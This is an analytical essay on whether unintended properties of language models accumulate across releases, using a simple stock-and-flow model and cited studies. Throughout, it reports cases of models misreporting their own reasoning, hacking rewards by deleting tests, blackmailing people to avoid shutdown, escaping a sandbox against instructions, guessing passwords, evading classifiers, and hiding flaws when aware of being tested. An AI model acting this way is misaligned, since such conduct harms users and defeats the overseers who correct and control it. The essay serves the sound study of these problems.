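# Do unintended properties of AI systems accumulate, or are they corrected faster than they arise?

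## Unintended properties and how releases add and remove them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn their behaviour from examples, and finished models regularly have habits that nobody intended. Some are trivial, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts one case, in which successive OpenAI models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. But a coding assistant that works around a security restriction to finish its task can do real damage.

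The leading developers now release a new or updated model every few months. Each release, internal or public, lets them train out faults they found in the last model, but it also brings new data and training tasks that can produce new faults. People who follow the field disagree about the net effect, partly because they disagree about what to count. Some think unintended properties accumulate from release to release, some think developers correct them faster than they arise, and some think they are becoming rarer but potentially more harmful.

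### What counts as an unintended property

An unintended property is a stable tendency of an AI system that its developers did not specify and would not have chosen. One-off oddities do not count. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Asked whether 5+8=13, the model called the sum incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. The researchers asked it about a similar sum in dozens of wordings, twenty times each. It denied the sum every time after "Does 2+5=7?" and never after "Would 2+5=7?". The trigger is narrow and hard to guess, but the tendency is highly stable.

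It is also not a missing ability, since Haiku 4.5 can add. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally distinguish a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which makes it less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks.

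A single answer can show both a missing ability and an unintended property. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report on tests, abilities and faults published with the model, reproduces a case in which the model failed to solve a visual puzzle about folding a cube. It guessed the answer from the puzzle's familiar look, then told the user that it had looked at how the diagonals meet along the edges. Claiming an analysis it never did is the unintended property, and a more capable successor that solves this puzzle could still do the same on a harder one.

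Developers train their models to refuse many harmful requests, so a persistent readiness to help with fraud despite that training is an unintended property. When a person uses a model's ordinary writing skill for fraud, the misuse starts with the person and doesn't reveal a hidden tendency in the model. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, one AI model probes another in many simulated situations and a judge model scores the results. The audit scores cooperation with misuse separately from what a model does on its own initiative, such as taking destructive steps the user never requested. Its broad score for "misaligned behavior" combines the two, so that score can fall because the model refuses harmful requests better, shows more self-restraint, or both.

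Users may also dislike something the developer chose on purpose. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened the model's help with cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the outcry. Anthropic, which had estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, apologised and made the limits visible. The restriction was intended, since Anthropic designed it and described it in the system card. When such a safeguard catches harmless requests by mistake, however, that effect is unintended.

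Outsiders can make this distinction only where the developer has published its intentions. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives as one purpose of it that people can tell "a bug or a feature" apart. OpenAI also explains why its models still depart from the document:

- Training lags behind the latest version of the text, which usually aims up to three months ahead of the present.
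- Training can teach something inconsistent with the document by accident.
- No training covers every situation that real use throws up.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then go astray in new situations.

Counting flaws by comparing a model with its published specification can mislead. If the specification changes before the model does, the count includes a gap that did not arise in the model. And when training teaches a behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI says it will adjust either the behaviour or the Model Spec. Adjusting the Model Spec removes the flaw from the count without changing the model.

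Counting new flaws also requires a rule for what counts as one. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as a property that some metric can measure, and a behavioural shift as a change in that metric between versions that exceeds a set threshold. In the paper's invented example, a medical chatbot tells users with urgent symptoms to seek immediate help 85% of the time in its first version, 90% in its second and 20% in its third. With a threshold of ten percentage points, only the drop to 20% is a shift. It is also a regression, meaning something a newer release does worse than the one before it. Regressions would show up in a release history, the dated record of a developer's models with what the developer measured, found and changed in each. A lower threshold would count smaller declines as new flaws, so any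 figure for "new flaws per release" depends partly on the threshold chosen.

### How a model is made, and where properties get in

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work into stages that overlap in practice, and a model can gain or lose a property at nearly all of them.

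The first long stage is pretraining. Developers gather a huge number of examples, largely from the internet, filter out duplicates and harmful material, and train the model on the rest for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model learns to predict how a text continues, and it picks up the writers' habits as well as facts. Romero and colleagues think this is the most likely reason why language models can take on different personality types. Filtering the data can prevent an unintended property from arising. If one arises anyway, repeating pretraining to fix that single fault would be wasteful, so developers mostly try to deal with it later.

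Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training material for Opus 5. Training on such data is one way a property can pass from one model to a later one. This report calls that inheritance, and it can also happen through shared rewards, training tasks or weights.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with suitable answers. Developers take these examples from many collections, each with its own purpose, and the combination can teach the model things that no single collection was meant to teach. Murray and colleagues could show this in Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, because Ai2 has released all of the model's training data. Tülu 3 tended to answer with computer code when a user wrote in elaborate, formal English. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those appearances are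 in one collection of coding exercises. The model had learned to associate formal English with programming questions. Even a very small share of the data can have unintended effects. Training on 220 prompts about Tülu 3's own identity, in a set of 940,000, led it to say that Ai2 had made other companies' models.

Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process strengthens whatever earns a high reward. For maths and code, a program can check the result. For most other tasks, developers rely on human preferences. The RLHF Book's slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, explain that people find many goals easy to judge but hard to write down as an exact reward. In both cases the reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and where the two differ, the model may learn reward hacking, which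 means earning the reward by a route the task's designers did not intend. Anthropic ran an automated review of about one and a half million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. The clearest worrying pattern was a confident final answer that the model's own reasoning could not support. The review also found some cases of editing or deleting tests to pass them. Seeing a behaviour during reinforcement learning does not prove that reinforcement learning created it, but the developer can use it to identify which rewards and tasks to examine before releasing the model.

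After that, the weights stay fixed and the developer builds a product around them. The developer can add a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that precedes the user's conversation, and outside safeguards, which are separate programs that inspect requests or answers and block or reroute some of them. These safeguards can change a product a great deal. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, but found in capability tests that Fable 5 performs much like Mythos 5 when its safety classifiers don't trigger and like the older Opus 4.8 when they do.

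Safeguards can also add unintended properties. When Opus 5's classifiers hand a conversation to Opus 4.8, the combined system scores slightly worse on some measures of alignment than Opus 5 alone, because the older model behaves less well. Anthropic still considers the combination safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable. This is a small example, but it means that a list of the model's flaws will not match a list of the system's flaws.

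After releasing a system, developers watch how people use it, collect complaints and issue updates, usually by further fine-tuning because that avoids a new round of pretraining. Releasing in steps and using what is learned from each step to improve the next is called iterative deployment.

### Removing a tendency and suppressing it

A correction is any change to training, instructions or safeguards that aims to remove or suppress an unintended property. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, post-training changes a model's weights, whereas a prompt affects only the model's internal signals during the current call and leaves the weights unchanged. A prompt can therefore suppress a tendency without removing it, and the tendency is still there when the prompt is taken away. OpenAI used both approaches with the goblins. It cleaned the training data and rewards for later models, and it added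 an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex, for a model already in training.

Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 had learned to reject true claims about inventions from about 250 training examples that rejected false ones, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. The model denied, for instance, that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers trained new versions with different amounts of this material. Removing the original examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding examples in which the model accepts a true claim. Every version still correctly rejected more than 90% of false claims, which is what the original examples were meant to teach.

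A later test changed only what the model reads before the question. Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures found in Claude models but did not eliminate them. In Tülu 3, almost any preceding text helped. Even examples of the unwanted denials left the denial rate lower than with the question alone, apparently because the habit was tied to short questions with nothing before them. An instruction that seems to fix a failure may therefore work only because it adds text, and the failure can return when a user asks the bare question through a different product.

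Changing the weights does not guarantee removal either, because further training can leave a tendency in place and only make it less likely to show. The practical check is to remove the prompt and the safeguards, then measure the behaviour again in the situations that used to trigger it.

### A simple balance

The stock of flaws is the set of unintended properties a system has at a given time, whether or not anyone has found them. It grows when new flaws arise faster than existing ones are removed. The following calculation is a simplified illustration with invented numbers.

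Let each release bring *a* new unintended properties. A share *d* of them is detectable, in the sense that the developer's tests and monitoring can find them. With each release the developer corrects a share *r* of the detectable flaws that the previous release carried. Nobody can correct the undetectable ones on purpose, but retraining may happen to wipe out a share *p* of them. With *D* for the detectable stock and *U* for the undetectable stock:

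*D*(new) = (1 − *r*) × *D*(old) + *d* × *a*

*U*(new) = (1 − *p*) × *U*(old) + (1 − *d*) × *a*

A stock stops changing when departures equal arrivals. For detectable flaws, this means *rD* = *da*, so *D* tends to *da*/*r*. Similarly, *U* tends to (1 − *d*)*a*/*p*. If *p* is zero, nothing leaves the undetectable stock, so it grows without limit.

Take *a* = 10, *d* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5, and start from no flaws at all.

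| After release | Detectable stock | Undetectable stock, *p* = 0 | Undetectable stock, *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 16.0 | 20 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 16.0 | 40 | 17.6 |
| 40 | 16.0 | 80 | 19.7 |

The number of detectable flaws settles at 16 within a few releases, because eight arrive with each release and each lasts two releases on average. That average is the correction lag, the time from a flaw's first appearance to the first release without it. Undetectable flaws are only a fifth of new flaws, but with *p* = 0 they make up 40 of the 56 present after twenty releases. A developer who looks only at the list of known faults would see a count that stays stable after the first few releases.

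In this example, better detection eventually reduces the total more than better correction does. With *p* = 0, if the developer fixes every detectable flaw by the next release (*r* = 1), the total after twenty releases is 48. If *r* stays at 0.5 but *d* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the total is 38. Over the first few releases, better correction gives the lower total because few undetectable flaws have accumulated yet.

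Nobody knows how large the undetectable share is in reality. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) studies unintended behaviours that arise from signals in training data that neither human annotators nor the strongest models can effectively spot before training. But a property that is invisible in the data may still be easy to see in the finished model, so the paper's findings are not an estimate of 1 − *d*. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, also makes the share hard to estimate because it can hide a tendency during the tests meant to reveal it.

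There is slightly more evidence about *p*. Murray and colleagues followed several of Tülu 3's accidental habits through two later rounds of training that did not target them. The researchers could not predict which habits would grow stronger and which would weaken, but in general the habits did not disappear. Versions of the model with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion weights, fine-tuned on the same data, all showed the habits tested. This evidence comes from stages and sizes of one model family rather than successive releases, and a developer who replaces most of the data might lose many old habits. Still, where data carries over, it is reasonable to worry that *p* is close to zero.

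So far *a* has been constant. Suppose instead that arrivals grow by 10% per release, perhaps because models take on more kinds of work. The detectable stock then approaches *da*(1 + *g*)/(*r* + *g*), where *a* is the current number of arrivals and *g* is their growth rate, so it eventually grows as fast as arrivals do. Starting from *a* = 10, with *d* and *r* as before, the stock reaches about 90 after twenty releases, compared with 16 with constant arrivals. No fixed *r* prevents this growth, because even with *r* = 1 each release carries its own new flaws, and more of them every time. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 1 cuts the stock by almost half, but 10% growth makes up the difference in six or seven releases.

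This balance simplifies how real flaws behave. A new testing method can make a whole class of hidden flaws detectable at once, and a correction can create a new flaw, which would belong under *a*.

### Three meanings of "net accumulation"

The balance also counts every flaw equally, whether it is a verbal tic or a habit of deleting files, so it is a poor measure of danger. Danger also depends on severity, which is how much harm a flaw does when it appears, and exposure, which is how often circumstances bring it out. Exposure depends on how many people use the system, what they use it for, and what it can access.

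"Net accumulation" can therefore mean that a system has more flaws, that it has more harmful flaws, or that its expected harm is greater. The expected harm from one flaw is the number of uses, times the chance that a use triggers the flaw, times the harm done each time. The system's expected harm is the sum over all its flaws.

Suppose a release has twenty flaws, each of which appears once in 10,000 uses and causes one unit of harm. Its successor has ten equally rare flaws, nine that cause one unit of harm and one that causes a hundred. The number of flaws has halved, but one is now severe, and the expected harm per 10,000 uses has risen more than fivefold, from 20 units to 109. If the successor also gets three times as much use, the total expected harm is more than sixteen times what it was. People who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether the successor is better or worse,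 depending on which of these measures they use.

Published figures rarely settle whether unintended properties accumulate or are corrected faster than they arise. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company, it caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions about as often as it had with Mythos 5, in less than one completion in 10,000. A rate just under that ceiling would mean nearly a hundred attempts per million completions. In one of the rarer and more serious cases, an intermediate version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. The harm from an attempt like that depends on what the account can reach, which a rate per completion doesn't measure.

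## The case that unintended properties accumulate

In the simple balance above, the stock of flaws grows without limit if hidden flaws never leave it, or if each release brings more new flaws than the last. The case for accumulation gives reasons to expect both. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. A developer's specification, with the tests that check it, settles only a small part of what a model does.
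2. Every change in training alters behaviour outside that part as well as inside it.
3. Developers correct only what they notice, so the flaws that survive are increasingly the ones that are hard to notice.
4. New abilities bring models into situations for which nobody specified any behaviour.
5. A new property can arise without anyone's effort, whereas finding one takes work.
6. So each release adds unintended properties faster than developers remove them, and the stock grows.

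None of the writers discussed below defends this whole chain, and the evidence for some of its steps is much better than for others.

### Behaviour that training leaves open

Suppose a game-playing program earns a reward for reaching a coin that is always on the right of the screen. "Get the coin" and "move right" earn the same reward, so the program may learn either. If it learns to move right, the mistake only shows when somebody moves the coin. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* (2026) uses this example to explain how a capable system can end up with the wrong goal.

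*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Because these models score about the same, arbitrary details of the training determine which one the developer gets.

To show this, the researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On the standard test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The fall in the average is a familiar failure, but the wider spread means that models with nearly the same standard test scores had learned different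 things. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease likewise differed more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from their training data.

This supports the claim that a specification leaves much open, but it is a problem for the conclusion that unintended properties accumulate. If every retraining independently picks one model from a large set of equally good ones, it removes old unintended properties as easily as it adds new ones, so the properties would change but their number would not grow. They can accumulate only if new models inherit them from old ones.

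### Emergent misalignment

The best experimental support for side effects of training is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered and named in 2025. They found that training a model on one narrow bad habit can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original training examples, in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. After fine-tuning on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

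The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found a rate of 20% on eight questions its researchers had picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

The original study also had two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment on the original tests, so insecure code alone did not seem to be enough to cause it. Betley's team suggested that the misalignment depended on whether the examples implied bad intentions in the assistant. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching control did give misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when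 the test questions had a similar classroom framing, but almost never without it.

The effect varies widely across other models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried the insecure code on twelve open models, training each twice with different random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. In five of the seven affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the insecure-coding skill before any misalignment appeared, so stopping early would have avoided the misalignment with little loss of that skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data as well and behaved better more broadly. The two results are compatible, because a run that stops early may fit its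 data less closely.

Insecure code is also a fairly weak cause of misaligned answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models under one procedure, fine-tuning each on thirteen harmful datasets. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate afterwards, their score is

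(*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

The measure is how much worse the fine-tuning made a model, as a fraction of how much worse it could have become. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, it ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The two newest models changed least, but this may not mean that developers are getting the problem under control. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method did not modify large parts of it. The other, Gemma-4-31B, averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 on deception. With that score, a model that initially deceived on 60% of the test items would rise to 77%.

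Starting with a less misaligned model doesn't seem to prevent emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues that used four sets of pretraining data. Models trained on each set developed emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, including those that had been the least misaligned beforehand.

So a narrow change in training can have wide, unintended effects, but this doesn't mean every narrow change does. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same requests with good answers, which they did for twelve of their thirteen datasets, the eight behaviours hardly changed. Most of the experiments also use data that a developer would try to exclude. The most important exception for real releases is reward hacking, which occurs in ordinary training and also led to emergent misalignment in earlier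 work that Domingues and colleagues cite. Tülu 3's tendency to answer formal English with computer code also came from ordinary data, but it is a much milder fault.

### What correction leaves behind

Outside the laboratory, training data usually contains a few bad examples among many good ones, and a developer who notices a problem can add more good ones. To test the effect of mixing in good examples, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers told it to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code examples, the rate was 22.3%.

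In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and the fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The researchers also tried to repair a GPT-4o model trained only on insecure code by training it further on 10,000 helpful and honest conversations. Misaligned answers fell to about 0.1% on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python format. Both are large improvements, and 0.41% is low, but a developer who ran only the standard questions would have thought the problem practically gone and had no reason to look for what remained.

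This kind of selection doesn't require a model to hide anything. In the earlier calculation, undetectable flaws come to make up most of those remaining simply because developers keep removing the others. This happens even when each retraining removes a tenth of the undetectable flaws and the total levels off. Correcting only visible flaws changes which flaws remain but doesn't by itself increase their number.

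Training may also make flaws harder to detect. The survey with the coin example describes work by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which penalising misbehaviour caught by a monitor could lead to subtler misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Evaluation awareness could also hide flaws during testing.

How much this matters depends on whether a model's flaws are connected. *nicholas decker in hell*, a satirical story on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mocks the plan to fix AI problems as they arise. A scholar in hell clubs a captive for having an unwelcome thought and declares the problem solved because the captive has learned not to want it. The narrator expects the reply that an AI's faults will be random and unrelated, like a misplaced rune in a spell book. If so, developers can remove them one at a time, but if many faults share a cause, fixing one leaves that cause to produce others.

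### Longer tasks and a disputed repair

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how a new ability can expose a fault. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, discussed OpenAI's report that July. OpenAI had built an internal model to work alone for very long periods. In one task, its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox, then posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when blocked, and OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught the behaviour.

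This evidence supports accumulation less strongly than it first appears to. OpenAI had specified what to do, since the instruction allowed only Slack. The model's persistence and skill in getting past the barrier were new, but earlier models may have had the same tendency without the means to act on it. If so, the number of unintended properties stayed the same while the expected harm rose.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from what it had seen. Before restoring access, it trained the model to keep better track of instructions, added monitoring that can stop a session, and gave users a clearer view of long runs. Mowshowitz praised the pause and the candour but objected that these fixes mostly catch the model's attempts without removing the tendency behind them. He thinks a developer who uses repeated releases to "patch the marginal issue over and over" will eventually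 face a disaster, but that the same process can work if the developer uses it to find the underlying problem. He is criticizing one way of correcting models and does not claim that flaws are multiplying.

### Pessimism without a rising count

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks most current models are fairly well aligned. In November 2025 he argued that this success is weak evidence about the harder problems to come. People can still read what a current model did and judge whether it was wrong, so they can find a fault, train against it and check the result. That stops working once the model's actions are too complex for them to judge. He also expects more capable models to be better at hiding bad tendencies, and he worries about training on long real-world tasks that reward gaining money and influence. He put the chance of catastrophe by each of these routes at less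 than half. In terms of the balance, Hubinger expects *d*, the detectable share of new flaws, to fall. He does not say that flaws have accumulated so far.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI with present methods would be fatal. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the book's online supplement, holds that current training can only really produce nice surface behaviour. A model may be helpful in ordinary use because its drives happen to produce helpful behaviour there, but in unusual situations the same drives would lead it to act differently. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared this to the human taste for sugar and fat, which led people to eat well until they learned to make junk food.

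Two papers argue that experience with early models is unlikely to solve this problem. *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* argues that warning signs don't help people who don't know what to do about them. *Will there be warning shots?* adds that unmistakable warnings may never come while AIs are still too weak to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet faking tests on hard coding problems and an early version of Claude Opus 4 trying to write self-spreading malware. People noticed all of these faults, and the supplement quotes Anthropic's view that the final Opus 4 behaved roughly like other deployed models. A list of failures can't show a trend unless it also includes the ones that went away. But their conclusion doesn't depend on a trend. One deep mismatch between a model's drives and human interests would be enough for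 it, so a rise or fall in the number of flaws would not settle whether they are right.

### Where the argument falls short

Behaviour that nobody specified is often fine. Fine-tuning is useful because models extend what they learn to cases the examples didn't cover, and the developer would usually have approved of the result. New abilities enlarge the range of unspecified behaviour, but the argument for accumulation holds only if the number of bad tendencies within that range also grows.

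The difference in effort is real but may shrink. Once a developer has turned an incident into a test, it can run that test on every later model, and one discovery about the training data may explain several faults. Murray and colleagues call their findings reassuring because a behaviour with an identifiable cause can in principle be fixed. The effort of searching for faults makes them accumulate only if the amount of behaviour that needs checking grows faster than developers' capacity to check it.

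It also doesn't follow that the stock of flaws grows just because each release adds some, since the stock levels off if old flaws disappear as fast as new ones arrive. A defender of accumulation has to show either that hidden flaws almost never disappear or that the number of new flaws keeps rising. Tülu 3's habits generally survived two later rounds of training, which is some evidence that hidden flaws persist. If the claim about new abilities is right, the number of new flaws might rise, but the experiments on emergent misalignment don't test this claim because they measure what one round of fine-tuning does to one model.

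## The case that they are corrected faster than they arise

People who think flaws are corrected faster than they arise mostly accept that new releases bring new ones, but they think these are easier to find and remove than their opponents believe. They argue that real use exposes flaws that laboratory tests miss, that most of these can be fixed with fairly simple changes in training, and that developers then test every later model for them. AI models now do much of the searching too, so the search should improve as the models do.

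In the simple balance, the case is that *d* and *r* are high and rising. Suppose a developer starts with 36 flaws, the level at which the earlier example settles when *p* = 0.1. If the developer raises *d* from 0.8 to 0.95 and *r* from 0.5 to 0.9, the total falls towards 16, even though each release still adds ten new flaws.

### Learning from use

The argument for iterative deployment depends on how AI progresses. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, OpenAI says it now expects continuous progress, in which each system is similar enough to the next that developers can use what they learn from one to make the next safe. If artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, instead arrived in a sudden jump, weaker systems would teach developers little about it. The best developers could do would be to practise by treating those systems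 with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first held back.

OpenAI had already made part of this argument in 2022, two years after opening GPT-3 to outside developers. It wrote that releasing its models had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. People often misused the models in different ways from the ones the company had feared most.

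Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes a bolder version of this argument from Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He thinks alignment is less difficult than people expected, since "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a great deal of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress so far has been very smooth.

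Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the company's 2025 statement. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks it subtly tips OpenAI towards releasing a model unless someone can prove an immediate danger. The statement does warn that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones. The optimists have to show that developers learn from releases, and also that they correct more unintended properties than they introduce.

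### The improvement during 2025

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In early 2025 he was worried enough to write an internal memo, because developers were greatly increasing the amount of reinforcement learning. Some theories of misalignment predicted that this would produce models that pursue their own goals and deceive people about them.

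*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes unintended properties in the first heavily trained models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and o3 lied a lot. xAI's Grok 4 called itself "MechaHitler". Most of these models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates, though Anthropic corrected most of this before release.

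Leike says the memo "didn't age well". On Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) scored much better on alignment than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (both May 2025), and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) improved on it again. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike calls the audit very imperfect but the best measure available, and says fixed tests and users' impressions are consistent with its results.

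Other measurements of the same models are less uniform. In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports how often three models cheated on coding tasks:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems on which earlier models often cheated | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Impossible tasks, minimal instructions | 80% | 53% | 55% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 45% | 20% | 35% |

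All three rates fell between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. But cheating disappeared only on the problems in the first row, which Anthropic had picked from its own training tasks because it already knew models cheated on them. On impossible tasks, Opus 4.5 still cheated about a third of the time even when explicitly told not to, more often than Sonnet 4.5 did.

Models might also have scored better on the audit because they had learned to recognise it. Anthropic's researchers tested this by suppressing the internal signals that seemed to mark a situation as a test and checking whether the models behaved worse. Misbehaviour rose moderately in Sonnet 4.5. It rose only slightly on a few tests in Opus 4.5, and suppressing random signals sometimes had similar effects.

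Leike attributes part of this difference to a correction Anthropic made while developing Opus 4.5, when it found and removed a training dataset that caused a lot of evaluation awareness. He says the model ended up much less aware of tests and much less misaligned, and concludes that evaluation awareness explains little of the year's progress, although he can't speak for other companies' models. The system card, however, describes the changes as only partly effective. An early version of Opus 4.5 remarked less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it might be in a test, but the rate of such remarks rose back to about Sonnet 4.5's level during training.

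### How Anthropic corrected agentic misalignment

Leike's main lesson from 2025 is that simple interventions work very well, and his example is agentic misalignment. Tests for it put a model in an invented situation where it acts on its own and can reach a goal, or avoid a shutdown, by doing something clearly wrong. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer up to 96% of the time in the best-known scenario. Anthropic added example answers, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the model that scores answers. The rate was essentially zero in Sonnet 4.5, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone on this test.

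The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), traces the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Almost all of Anthropic's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and done what AIs in such stories often do. It behaved considerably better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude. This kind of cause supports the view that unintended properties are corrected faster than they arise, because a developer can fill a gap in the training data without giving up anything the model needs.

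The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like those used to test it. Its average misalignment rate on three tests, including the blackmail test, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on test-like scenarios did not improve the model's results on a separate, broader audit. The researchers consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

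A different dataset worked better. In it, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the model never faces the dilemma itself. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this data matched the results of 28 times as much test-like data, and the model also did better on the broader audit.

A score near zero on the blackmail test doesn't mean the same thing for every model. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 passed it but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The correction was quick and lasting on the test, but Sonnet 4.5's result was weak evidence of how it would behave in other situations. In July 2026, Anthropic published new cases of models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

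### From failure to restored access at OpenAI

The incident with OpenAI's long-running model, which posted to GitHub against its instructions, is also the most complete public example of iterative deployment working as intended. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company caught the problem because it had limited and monitored the model's internal use.

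The existing tests assumed shorter tasks, and many safety controls judged one action at a time. Over hours or days, a model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to a result nobody would approve. OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. That finding matters to the optimists' argument because a test built from an old failure has little value if a model can pass it without behaving better elsewhere.

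OpenAI also traced some of the trouble to its models becoming worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. Training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. This partly answers Mowshowitz's objection that the fixes leave the underlying tendency in place, though the objection still applies to the new monitor, which follows the whole course of a task but only catches bad attempts.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to stop, which had no effect only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account.

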